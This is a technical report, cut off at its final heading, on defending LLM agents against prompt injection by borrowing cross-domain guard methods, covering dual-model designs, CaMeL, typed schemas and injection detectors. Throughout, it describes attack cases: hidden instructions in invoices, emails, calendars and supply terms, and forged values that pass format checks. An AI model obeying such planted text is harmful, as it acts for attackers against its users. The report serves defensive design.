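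Syntactic verification checks that the data has the permitted form. Semantic verification checks that the values make sense to the application that will receive them. An illustrative policy for the invoice could look like this:

| Field | Syntactic check | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Eight digits | The number is on the list of open orders |
| Invoice date | Digits and hyphens in the form 2026-10-07 | The date exists and is not in the future |
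| Quantity | One to five digits | More than zero and no more than the order |
| Unit price | Digits, a point, two digits | Within the range the order system accepts |
| Total | Digits, a point, two digits | Quantity multiplied by unit price |
| Account number | 22 letters and digits in the UK's international format | The two check digits agree with the rest |

If a captured transformer filled an invoice's quantity field with 9,000 letters to try to crash the order system, the syntactic check would reject it. A date of 30 February or a quantity of zero has the right form but fails the semantic check, as would an invoice for 40 bearings at £12.50 that didn't total £500.00. Both checks depend on someone having written down exactly what the order system expects. A loose rule, such as "any text up to 10,000 characters", leaves the checker little to enforce. Some semantic checks also need information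 from the high side, here a current list of orders, which somebody has to keep up to date.

Everfox describes a hardware engine for the structural check and either hardware or software for the check against the application. Hardware suits the structural check because the rules are few and rarely change, and because a fixed circuit has no program for an attacker's data to modify.

### Release, quarantine and records

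The guard sends the new file to the order system over the new connection only if the invoice passes. Smooks (2021), an open-source project for processing data, describes a filter for military images in the NITF format that unpacks each file, checks it and repacks it for delivery. When verification fails, the filter sets the file aside for a person.

Quarantine keeps suspect files from reaching the high side while staff decide what to do with them, but staff need a safe way to examine the files. If a clerk opens an attacker's PDF on an office computer to see why it failed the checks, the attack runs on that computer. The centre also notes that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material gets longer or arrives more often.

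The guard should send nothing useful back to the sender. If a refusal gave the reason, an attacker could correct one field at a time until a file got through. The centre calls this opaque operation. Its drawback is that honest suppliers who mistype an order number won't learn of the mistake from the guard.

A guard can also fail, and the secure response is usually to stop all transfer until staff restore the checks. If a late message would do more harm than an unsafe one, the centre suggests raising a critical alert and sending data by an alternative route while staff investigate.

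Logs record what arrived, which checks ran, what the guard decided and who changed its configuration. They don't stop an attack in progress, but staff can use them to reconstruct one and notice unusual traffic. This works only if the attacker cannot alter the logs and something examines them. The centre does not want a CDS to depend on people watching the records, and recommends tools that learn normal patterns and alert staff to departures. It also lists attacks on audit and timekeeping systems as threats, since an intruder may start there to weaken the guard indirectly.

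### Why simple formats matter

Antivirus software looks for signs of known malware or for behaviour that resembles it, so it may miss a new attack. Transforming the data and then checking all of it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The damaged font disappears from the invoice even if nobody has seen that attack before, because the new format has no fonts.

A filter can check data completely only if the format is simple. An eight-digit order number has 100 million possible values, but a filter can confirm that a value is one of them by reading eight characters. It does the same few things every time, so an attacker can't choose a value that makes it behave unexpectedly. A filter can't check a PDF as completely because the file can contain fonts, pictures, scripts, several versions of the same page, and references from one part of the file to another. Two PDF programs can also display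 different text from the same file, so the filter may approve something other than what the recipient sees.

The best formats for checking are lists of independent records, where a checker can judge each record without looking at the others. Values that depend on each other can cause errors. For example, a message may state that it contains three lines when it contains four, and a receiving program that trusts the stated number may write the fourth line over something else in memory. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, advises developers to list all such relationships in a formal model of the format and generate the checking code from the model automatically, even for formats that seem simple.

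The same agency has tried to extend this method to ordinary documents. DARPA's *Safe Documents* describes a programme to find simpler subsets of existing formats that keep their essential functions, and to build parsers that developers can prove correct for those subsets. A parser is the part of a program that reads a format. The programme also covers translators that convert existing files into the safer subset. A supplier's PDF could then stay in PDF format, with fewer features.

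Avoiding the complex document would be cheaper. The centre advises organisations to consider changing their business practices before they buy another CDS, because running one is likely to cost far more than running other systems of similar size. The manufacturer could ask suppliers to enter invoices in a web form with six fields. The guard would then have no PDF to open, and the pipeline would not need its riskiest component.

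Complex data also limits how well a guard can prevent leaks. There are practically unlimited ways to hide information inside valid data, such as making tiny changes to the colours in a photograph. The centre therefore says that a CDS handling complex data types can reduce the capacity of a hidden channel but is unlikely to eliminate it.

### Raise the Bar and the American control catalogue

The quality of each filter is only part of what makes a guard trustworthy, because a good filter is useless if data can get past it. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) addresses this through a strategy called Raise the Bar. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox MESA Added to NCDSMO Baseline List* describes it as an effort to strengthen the technical standards of products that protect classified information, and an NSA office lists products after laboratory assessment. Engineers remember its design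 principles by the acronym RAIN:

- Redundant: more than one component enforces each important rule, so a single failure does not open the boundary.
- Always invoked: every check runs on every item, with no shortcut for a trusted sender or a busy day.
- Independent implementations: the redundant components don't share the code or design that could make them fail together.
- Non-bypassable: no route exists from one side to the other that avoids the checks.

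Redundant filters add much less protection when they tend to fail together. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful file in a hundred. If their failures are unrelated, about one harmful file in 10,000 gets past both. If both use the same software library to read files, a flaw in the library may make them miss the same ones, leaving the rate near one in a hundred.

A guard is non-bypassable if it is the only route between two networks, and its filters are always invoked if they run on every item that reaches it. A guard can have one property without the other. If an administrator switches off a filter during maintenance and forgets to restore it, files can pass through unchecked even though the guard is still the only route. If a forgotten maintenance cable joins the two networks directly, data can bypass the guard even though its filters run on every item that reaches it.

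The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turns similar ideas into requirements in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control AC-4, on information flow enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved rules on how information moves within it and between connected systems. Organisations then select from a long list of numbered enhancements, many of them specific to transfers between security domains.

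| AC-4 enhancement | What it requires | In the invoice's journey |
|---|---|---|
| 7, one-way flow mechanisms | Hardware enforces the direction of flow | Intake |
| 12, data type identifiers | The system validates the type of data before it decides on the flow | Finding the true file type |
| 5, embedded data types | Limits on placing one type of data inside another | Archives attached to the PDF |
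| 24, internal normalised format | The system parses incoming data and regenerates it to its specification | Transformation |
| 14, filter constraints | Fully enumerated formats restrict structure and content | Verification |
| 27, redundant and independent filtering | Several independent mechanisms for each data type | Two unrelated checkers |
| 28, linear filter pipelines | Filters run in a sequence that access controls enforce | The fixed order of the steps |
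| 29, filter orchestration engines | Every filter finishes without errors, in the right order | A crashed checker blocks the invoice |
| 31, failed content transfer prevention | Content that fails a filter does not reach the receiving domain | Quarantine |
| 26, audit of filtering actions | The system records filtering actions and results | Logging |

A linear pipeline provides much of what the RAIN principles require. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes it as the usual method for fixed-format messages, with each filter isolated from the others and passing its result to the next. If the transformer's output is the syntactic checker's only input, and the syntactic checker's output is the semantic checker's only input, the invoice cannot skip a step. NIST notes that running filters for one data type in parallel creates openings for bypass.

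An AI agent can use the same arrangement. In the two-model design for the purchasing agent, the quarantined model does the transformer's job, and a small ordinary program checks the few values it writes. AC-4 doesn't mention language models, but a rule that the program must refuse any output that fails its check can apply to a model's output as easily as to a PDF converter's.

### The UK's move from a list of principles to a pipeline

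The NCSC first dealt with cross-domain solutions in 13 security principles. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports that the NCSC developed them through pilots with public and private bodies and tests by commercial laboratories. Each principle describes a protection against one type of attack, and an assessor measures a product against all 13 for a specific use. The first two address attacks through network protocols and through content. Everfox's account of these two covers much of the invoice's transfer, from the new connection on the far side to the recursive handling of embedded files.

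The NCSC also published design patterns for importing and exporting data. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* describes the steps of the import pattern: transforming complex formats into simple ones, checking the syntax and semantics of the result, and preventing active code such as macros from running on the destination system. The last step protects the manufacturer if harmful content gets past the earlier ones.

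In spring 2026 the NCSC changed its approach to cross domain, which it now describes as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organisation's data flows. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) states that cross domain is "not just a single appliance which sits between two networks". The guidance is for any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer greatly from one, including those outside defence and intelligence. It addresses attackers who can find or buy unknown flaws and combine several of them.

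Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the guidance's central idea as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between trust zones. A designer starts from a business function, such as importing documents, holding video calls or using a service in another environment, and traces the data from end to end. The pipeline's functions may run on several machines or services. This model suits an AI agent better than a single device at the boundary, because text that enters by email can pass through a summary, a memory and a database before it reaches a tool.

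According to *Cyber security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the new guidance contains six design principles, and the NCSC no longer recommends the 13 old ones for new end-to-end architectures. Digital Watch reports that the old principles will stay in the NCSC's Principles-Based Assurance approach for the medium term, so a supplier may still need to show how a product meets them. The NCSC is also deprecating the original import and export patterns and plans to replace them over time.

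That leaves a gap for engineers, because when the guidance appeared, Osborne Clarke described the template patterns and the practical advice on choosing technology as still to come. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, advertised a discussion of the NCSC's "evolving approach" for 1 October 2026 in an event notice titled *Cross domain*. The older import steps still clearly explain how a guard treats a file, but a designer should not present them as current NCSC advice.

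### A well-formed invoice with a false account number

All the controls described so far protect the receiving system from data that would damage it or carry something hidden into it, but none of them establishes that the data is true. If the attacker puts a real account number in the invoice's account field, the number has 22 characters and valid check digits, so it passes both kinds of verification and the guard delivers it.

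The centre's description of transformation requires the new file to keep the business information, so that it is "semantically equivalent" to the old one even though its bytes differ. An accurate transformer therefore preserves an account number whether it is true or false. Checking the sender's origin doesn't catch a false number either if a thief controls the supplier's real mailbox, because the message comes from the expected place.

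Whether the white-on-white paragraph gets through depends on the format. None of the six fields in the table can hold it, so the guard drops it. If the manufacturer adds a remarks field that permits ordinary sentences, the paragraph can pass because it contains only allowed characters. Transformation removes the white colour, so a clerk who reads the remark on the order system can now see it. The order system stores the text without acting on it, but a privileged model that looks up the order would also read it, as with the remarks field in the zone map. Judging the language itself is much harder for a filter than checking digits.

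## Passing only fixed-format data between agent components

A cross-domain guard can check a number completely but can barely check a sentence. Agent designers can therefore convert outside text into numbers, dates and choices from a list before passing it to a model that can use tools. The published designs differ mainly in which data they let through and what checks that data.

### Willison's two models and a controller

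Willison (2023) introduced the split between a quarantined and a privileged model in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His design also includes a controller, ordinary software that passes data between the models and carries out the privileged model's actions.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
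2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model sees only the two names. They work like placeholders in a parameterised query, except that here the controller keeps the values from the model.

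Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is in the set and pass it on. Much of the later work widens this exception.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It trusts whatever the user types, so an attacker can try to persuade the user to paste hostile text into a request. Every new feature gives a programmer another chance to pass outside text to the privileged model by mistake, and one leak undoes the protection. The proposal was a design with no measurements.

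### A catalogue of six patterns

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other companies and universities, collected designs of this kind in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so each pattern limits what the agent can do in exchange for security.

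| Pattern | What enters | What crosses | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request | A choice from predefined actions; no results return to the model | The program runs only actions on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The user's request, then tool results | Results can fill in the details of later calls | The program refuses calls outside the plan |
| Map-reduce | One document per isolated model | A yes or no, or a number | A format check, or a final step without a model |
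| Dual model | Outside text, to the quarantined model only | A named variable, or output under strict limits | The controller |
| Code, then execute | The user's request; the program later handles outside text | Values, from one program step to the next | The finished program fixes which calls can happen |
| Context minimisation | The user's request | A database query made from the request | The program deletes the request before the model writes its reply |

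Planning first would have stopped the bank fraud against the purchasing agent. If the plan is to read the mail, edit orders and write a summary, the program blocks calls to the tool that edits bank records. The hidden paragraph could still change which order the agent edits and what the summary says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message.

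Map-reduce narrows the attacker's choices much further. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model reading it wrongly answer "yes", but the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting an actual invoice. Designers can test any fixed format by checking whether hijacking the reader lets an attacker do anything they couldn't have done with an ordinary lie.

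Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, from résumé screening to software engineering.

### Replacing sentences with permitted types

A strict dual-model agent has trouble when its next action depends on the content of outside text. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs has to guess which of several thousand files to open unless it knows what the bug report describes. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the quarantined model return data to the privileged one in only four types: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a list that the designer has written and vetted. Free text never enters the privileged model's context. The model provider's structured-output feature, which forces a reply into a declared format, enforces these types.

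They built a conventional agent and a defended one for each of three tasks.

In the shopping task, the agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and tries to fulfil 500 written requests. The attacker adds a paragraph to one review of the right product, claiming that the product is a banned substance. In the defended agent, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model works from the median scores and the number of reviews, so one altered review among many has little effect.

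In the scheduling task, the agent arranges meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker answers each email with a request for the user's full calendar data. The defended agent's quarantined model returns only a list of time slots from a predefined set.

**Bug fixing.** The agent repairs 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems from GitHub. The attacker adds a line to the bug report asking for an unrelated file. In the defended design, the quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and returns a bug category, the expected size of the repair and a list of suspicious places. Each place is given as a file's position in a numbered list, two line numbers and a role from a fixed list. A planner that has never seen the report writes three repair plans from these values. A judge model that has seen the report picks the best plan but returns only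 its number.

| Task and model | Tasks completed without attack, conventional / defended | Attack success, conventional / defended |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The zeros are not very surprising, because the design removes the route that these attacks use. Each task used a single fixed attack text, so the test mostly confirms that the programmers built the boundary correctly. The completion rates are more informative. Review scores and meeting slots held everything the agent needed, but the agent completed about a third fewer bug repairs when it received only categories and line numbers. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in real bug reports, which a schema can't carry. They needed considerable testing on separate development bugs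 to find even this schema.

Two details of the design need tightening. Each number needs a range, because a whole number of unlimited length can encode any text, and a capable model might decode it. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent such decoding, but they reason that a whole number can't hold an instruction. The scheduling agent also copies the recipient's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without the privileged model reading it. That model has access to the calendar, so it will read the recipient's words if a later run loads the event's description.

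### CaMeL and its rules on values

Even if the two models are perfectly separated, an attacker can still change the values that the quarantined model returns. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains this with an example from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model never sees the address, and the controller carries out the steps the user asked for but sends the document to the attacker.

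*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes the same weakness. An injection can make a dual-model agent's quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends, even though it can't add a tool call.

CaMeL, the DeepMind system, adds a check on each value:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
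2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. The program can call tools, and it can ask the quarantined model to extract something from a text in a declared format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter records which values each new value came from. An address extracted from an email counts as outside data because the email does.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule for that tool. Reading the inbox is always allowed, but sending an email requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user.

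The marks that record a value's origin also record who may read it, which makes them a kind of confidentiality label. For the purchasing agent, the most important rule is an integrity rule. The tool that edits bank records accepts an account number only if accounts staff entered it. It rejects an account number from the mailbox, however convincing the email is and regardless of which tool calls the privileged model has written into its program.

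Because the privileged model writes the program before any data arrives, it has to know what form the data will take. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tool descriptions in two standard tests don't specify what the tools return, and that CaMeL agents couldn't complete a reasonable share of the tasks until this information was added. The paper describes adding it as modest work that a developer does once per set of tools. A guard's operators do the same job when they write down exactly what the order system expects.

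#### The original results

DeepMind tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks while some of the data it reads contains attackers' instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a security company, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

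The benchmark counted two successful attacks against CaMeL, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following a document that the attacker had written. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text search found the name of the attacker's hotel in them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, another system that tracks permissions on data, and the hotel test counted an attack against it for the same reason. TACIT completed a similar share of the tasks without splitting the agent into a planner and an executor, so the two-model structure may not be essential once software enforces rules on the data.

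#### Replications with other models

Later researchers have run CaMeL with a wider range of models, and its security has held up much better than its usefulness. *CapLite* (2026) covers 15 small language models on AgentDojo. On average, attackers succeeded in 0.14% of attempts (20 out of nearly 14,000), but the agents completed only 24.9% of the tasks even when not under attack. One of the models on which no attack succeeded completed fewer than a tenth of its tasks, so its security record mostly reflects how little it did.

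*MetaPermit* (2026) examined why the tasks fail, using 5,581 cases in which CaMeL blocked the attack but did not finish the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. CaMeL needs the privileged model to write one complete, well-formed program whose calls all satisfy the data rules, and some models do this much less reliably than others. A stronger model should therefore lose fewer tasks, which fits the gap between o3's results and those of the small models.

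*The LLMbda Calculus* also shows how much CaMeL's protection depends on its rules on values. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the share of completed tasks fell sharply. With the rules off, only the plan protected the agent, and 138 of 141 attempts in one category of attack succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. An agent builder who copies the two-model structure but leaves out the rules gets much less protection than CaMeL's published results suggest.

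The results also come from attack texts written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues point out that many earlier defences, which tried to detect injections or train models to resist them, looked nearly perfect on such tests until attackers adapted to the defences. A deterministic check is probably harder to get around than a trained classifier, but nobody has yet done a thorough independent test of CaMeL against attacks adapted to it.

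CaMeL can also leak private data through a program's behaviour, as its designers demonstrated. For example, a program can send a 1 if a private note contains a certain word and a 0 if it doesn't, although neither number is itself private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* identifies a related leak in refusals. An attacker who sees the full contents of a blocked request can learn about the private data in it, but seeing only the blocked tool's name is harmless. Guards avoid this leak by not telling senders why a message was blocked.

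### How much 28 bits can carry

Designers can measure how narrow a fixed format is. Suppose the manufacturer wants its purchasing agent to track whether goods will arrive as ordered. For each supplier email, the quarantined model may return only four values:

| Value | Permitted choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 200 on the company's list | 7.6 |
| Status | 4: confirmed, delayed, cannot deliver, needs a person | 2.0 |
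| Date | 365, from today onwards | 8.5 |
| Quantity | 1,000, from 1 to 1,000 | 10.0 |

The number of possible messages is 200 × 4 × 365 × 1,000, or 292 million. A message chosen from *N* possibilities carries log₂ *N* bits, which is about 28 here.

Suppose the company adds a remarks field of 500 characters. A standard keyboard set has 95 printable characters, including the space, so each character can carry log₂ 95, or about 6.6 bits, and the field can carry about 3,300 bits. The four values together hold about as much as four typed characters, so the remarks field can carry more than a hundred times as much. An honest remark would leave most of that capacity unused, but an attacker can use all of it.

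The count gives an upper limit on what an attacker can choose, and it helps identify formats that look narrow but aren't. A whole number with no maximum has no upper limit, and one with 1,000 digits can carry as much as the remarks field. The limits also add up across messages. About 120 emails at 28 bits each carry as much as the remarks field, though only if something on the trusted side joins the pieces and decodes them. A privileged model that starts a new context for each email never has the pieces in one place.

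The wording of the list matters as well as its length. Suppliers choose their own names, so a list of 200 names contains text that outsiders wrote. The quarantined model should return a supplier's number instead of its name, and the company should review any names that the program shows to the privileged model.

A schema also needs a value for text that fits none of the others. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent design whose quarantined model also has no tools. That model has standing instructions to return an explicit failure value, if the schema includes one, when it can't complete a request. Without a "needs a person" status, the manufacturer's model would have to classify a question about packaging as "confirmed" or "delayed".

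The provider's structured-output feature enforces the format inside a service that the manufacturer may be renting, so the manufacturer's own program should check every value again when it arrives. Confirming that a number is between 1 and 200 takes only a few lines of code.

### A false value in the right format

Twenty-eight bits are too few to carry an instruction, but they can still do harm. Suppose the manufacturer buys bearings from two suppliers, and the second hides instructions in an email. The quarantined model reads the email and returns four permitted values: the first supplier, "cannot deliver", tomorrow's date and a quantity of 40. The privileged model follows company policy for a failed delivery and adds 40 bearings to its open order with the second supplier. Every value has the right format, and every tool call is within the agent's permissions.

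Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they regard as distinct from prompt injection. The distinction matters little to the manufacturer, because the order has gone to the wrong company either way.

Semantic checks reduce the damage by comparing each value with records that the attacker can't write:

- The program identifies the supplier by the sender's address, as in the zone map, so the second supplier can report only on its own deliveries.
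- The quantity can't be more than the number on the open order, here 40.
- A new date must be within two weeks of the agreed one, which leaves 29 possible dates. Anything further away goes to a person.

These rules leave 4 × 29 × 40 = 4,640 combinations, or about 12 bits. An attacker who uses its own address can do little more than lie about its own delivery, which any supplier could already do in an ordinary email. This comes close to meeting the earlier test from the invoice example.

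An attacker who controls the first supplier's real mailbox can still report a failed delivery in its name, so the company may want a clerk to telephone before an order moves from one supplier to another. The records also have to be independent of the emails. If the program compares a new date with an "agreed" date that it copied from last week's email, an attacker who wrote both emails passes the check.

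### Advice to a plant as values in a schema

Plant engineers have the same choice when an AI system outside the plant advises the machinery inside it. The guidance on operational technology that the NCSC and its partners published in January 2026 recommends simple data formats and asks engineers to check traffic against a schema at each important trust boundary, for example in front of a controller. The boundary should accept only traffic that matches the expected structure and values. If a field holds encoded data, the check should decode it and examine the contents, which a rule on length or characters alone would miss. The purchasing agent needs the same care with any reference field that accepts 40 arbitrary letters and digits.

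In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, Andrew Ginter, who writes for Waterfall Security, a maker of one-way network hardware, applies this advice to AI. He imagines a cloud-based AI that makes complex optimisation decisions and sends them to a plant's controllers as commands in Modbus, an industrial protocol. He doubts that a firewall inspecting those commands could tell whether they are safe. Encryption and authentication don't help, since they only establish who sent the commands.

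In his alternative, the AI sends a small file to the production-management software inside the plant. The file can set a drum's orientation to "low" or "high" instead of the 23.2-degree angle a raw command would give. It can set heat to the 73% point of the safe operating range instead of 352 °C. A program can check the file against its schema in one pass.

Sending a percentage also keeps the temperature within the safe range, because the plant's own software holds that range and converts the percentage to a temperature. If the engineers set the range at 200 to 400 °C, then 73% means 346 °C, and no permitted value can produce 500 °C. The purchasing agent can use the same method by replacing the delivery date with a delay of 0 to 14 days. The order system adds the delay to the date it already holds, so the model cannot set a date in the past.

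Ginter admits that this is hard in practice because most plants have to use whatever protocol their vendors provide. An agent builder often has more freedom because they control the program around the model. They lose that freedom if the agent operates the supplier database by mouse and keyboard, where its actions resemble raw control commands. A safe setting can also be wrong for the product. The schema allows both drum positions, but the wrong one may ruin a batch, so the plant needs its own record of which position the current product requires.

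### Tasks that fit and tasks that don't

Fixed formats work when the privileged model needs only a few facts from the outside text and somebody can list the possible answers in advance. The manufacturer's purchasing work includes tasks of both kinds:

| Task | What has to cross | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Move a delivery | A status and a delay in days | Good; the program checks both against the open order |
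| Compare quotes | Price, quantity, delivery time | Good; ordinary software can do the comparison |
| Sort complaints | A category and a severity from 1 to 5 | Good for sorting; staff still read the complaint |
| Change a bank account | An account number | Poor; the format is exact, but no record can confirm a new number |
| Answer a technical question | The question | Poor; nobody can list the questions in advance |
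| Follow a supplier's onboarding document | Instructions | None; the text has to control the agent |

Research on agents shows the same division. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, selected six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, and CaMeL completed none of them. The paper attributes this to CaMeL's fixed constraints, since an agent may need to add a tool after it has started such a task. Six tasks is a small sample, and rival researchers have a reason to choose ones that CaMeL handles badly. But nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on older tests also struggled with *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which some of the text the agent finds contains helpful instructions.

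Tasks that tell the agent to obey a document are the hardest case. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a run of this task with CaMeL's rules on values turned off. The privileged model wrote a program that read the file and matched each instruction to a tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions, even though the structure of the design was intact and the program did exactly what the user had asked. Turning the rules on stops the attack but also stops the agent from obeying an honest file.

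Many everyday requests are a milder version of this. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds it to the calendar. A schema with a yes or no, a time slot and a duration can handle that. But the meeting's title and agenda are free text, so if they have to go into the calendar too, the agent can only move them unread or filter them.

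CaMeL usually asks the user about a doubtful value. Its designers warn that people who are asked for too many approvals start approving everything. A schema with good semantic checks needs fewer approvals, but someone has to write and maintain the rules for every tool. The manufacturer can do this for an agent that handles a few kinds of supplier email. A general assistant for the whole office would need rules for every kind of request the staff might make.

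## Filtering free text at the boundary

The bearings supplier emails the manufacturer 30 pages of new supply terms, and the manufacturer wants its agent to follow them when placing and cancelling orders. The terms cover price adjustments, minimum quantities, notice periods and a dozen exceptions. Nobody can predict which clause will matter to a later order, so no fixed format will cover every clause that might. The quarantined model therefore has to read the terms and summarize them in ordinary sentences, and the privileged model has to act on that summary.

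The privileged model would then belong in the zone for outside text, along with every tool it can call. The manufacturer could avoid this only if a filter made the summary safe as it crossed the boundary. Cross-domain guards make files safe by transforming them, verifying the result and using more than one filter, but each of these techniques is much less effective on prose.

### Rewriting the terms keeps their meaning

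Guards convert files to simpler formats to remove hidden code. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, gives the examples of converting a PDF to plain text and slides to images. It adds that some file types, such as XML, do not benefit from conversion.

Conversion also does little for the supplier's terms once they are plain text. Anything that can still mislead the model is in the sentences, and removing those would remove the terms.

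A model can paraphrase the sentences instead, which weakens attacks that depend on exact wording or style. Ye and colleagues found this when they reworded their forged reasoning.

Attacks that depend on meaning can survive paraphrasing. Suppose one clause states that the buyer will raise any order below 500 bearings to 500. The manufacturer never agreed to this and usually buys 40 at a time. An accurate summary reads "Minimum order: 500", and the privileged model orders 500. The paraphrase keeps the harmful term because it looks like business information, which a transformer has to preserve. It also removes the odd legal wording that might have made someone question the clause.

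The model that writes the summary reads the hostile text, so an attacker may be able to dictate the summary. An attacker may also be able to control the output of the PDF converter in a guard, but there a checker rejects everything except a few simple fields. A 2,000-character summary can carry about 13,000 bits, compared with 28 for the four fixed values in the supplier example, and no program can check that much free text completely.

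Summaries also lose information. Bousetouane (2026) points out in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that a summariser can drop a critical warning and an agent's memory can preserve malicious content. The manufacturer's summary might omit a 90-day notice period and keep the false minimum.

### No definition of "contains no instruction"

A guard can verify an order number because an engineer can define every valid one. Nobody has a definition of prose that contains no instructions, so a filter can't verify the summary in the same way.

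Terms of supply consist largely of instructions. The agent should follow a clause such as "The buyer must give 90 days' notice before cancelling." The false minimum has the same form, but the manufacturer agreed only to the notice clause, and the filter can't determine that from the text.

The same words can also be harmless in one place and an attack in another. For example, a security bulletin may quote an injection to warn people about it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), which studies detectors that read a model's internal signals, counts an attack as successful only if the model visibly does what the attacker asked, not if it merely quotes, translates or warns about the text. A filter that sees only the text can therefore only predict how another model will react to it.

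A filter could block known attack phrases. GCSB lists keyword search as a technique for finding words that may indicate classified or inappropriate material. It works reasonably well for markings with standard wording. David C warns against using it to stop prompt injection because attackers can rephrase an attack in infinite ways.

### What current detectors catch

Most products therefore use a detector, a classifier (often a small language model) that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection. The operator blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail.

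In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Purdue University and the AI company Perplexity, tested detectors on injections that mostly came from real websites. They started from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. For each attacked page, they made a copy without the injection so that a detector couldn't score well just by recognising the topic or layout.

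The table shows results for HTML pages. The paper reports accuracy and false alarms, and the miss rates can be calculated from those because half the test pages contain an attack.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20% | 4.0% |

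The general-purpose models either flag many harmless pages or miss many attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that the researchers trained on other pages from the same collection, does well on both measures. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models. Its results may not hold for other kinds of text. When the same pages were in Markdown, a plain-text format, it flagged 7.4% of the harmless ones.

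Attacks are rare in ordinary mail, so false alarms can far outnumber them. If one supplier email in 1,000 carried an injection, a detector with GPT-6 Astra's rates would flag about 143 honest emails for every attack, and one with BrowseSafe-Guard's rates would flag 13 or 14. Someone in purchasing would have to read them all and would soon learn that most alerts are false.

The benchmark also has no independent definition of an injection. Three language models each judged every candidate page twice, and the researchers kept the pages that received at least four of the six votes. If those models all fail to detect some type of attack, the test may not include it.

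A model that can recognise an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave the attacked pages to fifteen models twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when classifying the page. Asking the privileged model to watch for attacks while it works is therefore weak protection. A detector helps more when it runs as a separate step and ordinary software blocks whatever it flags before the privileged model reads it.

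### Attackers who adjust to the defence

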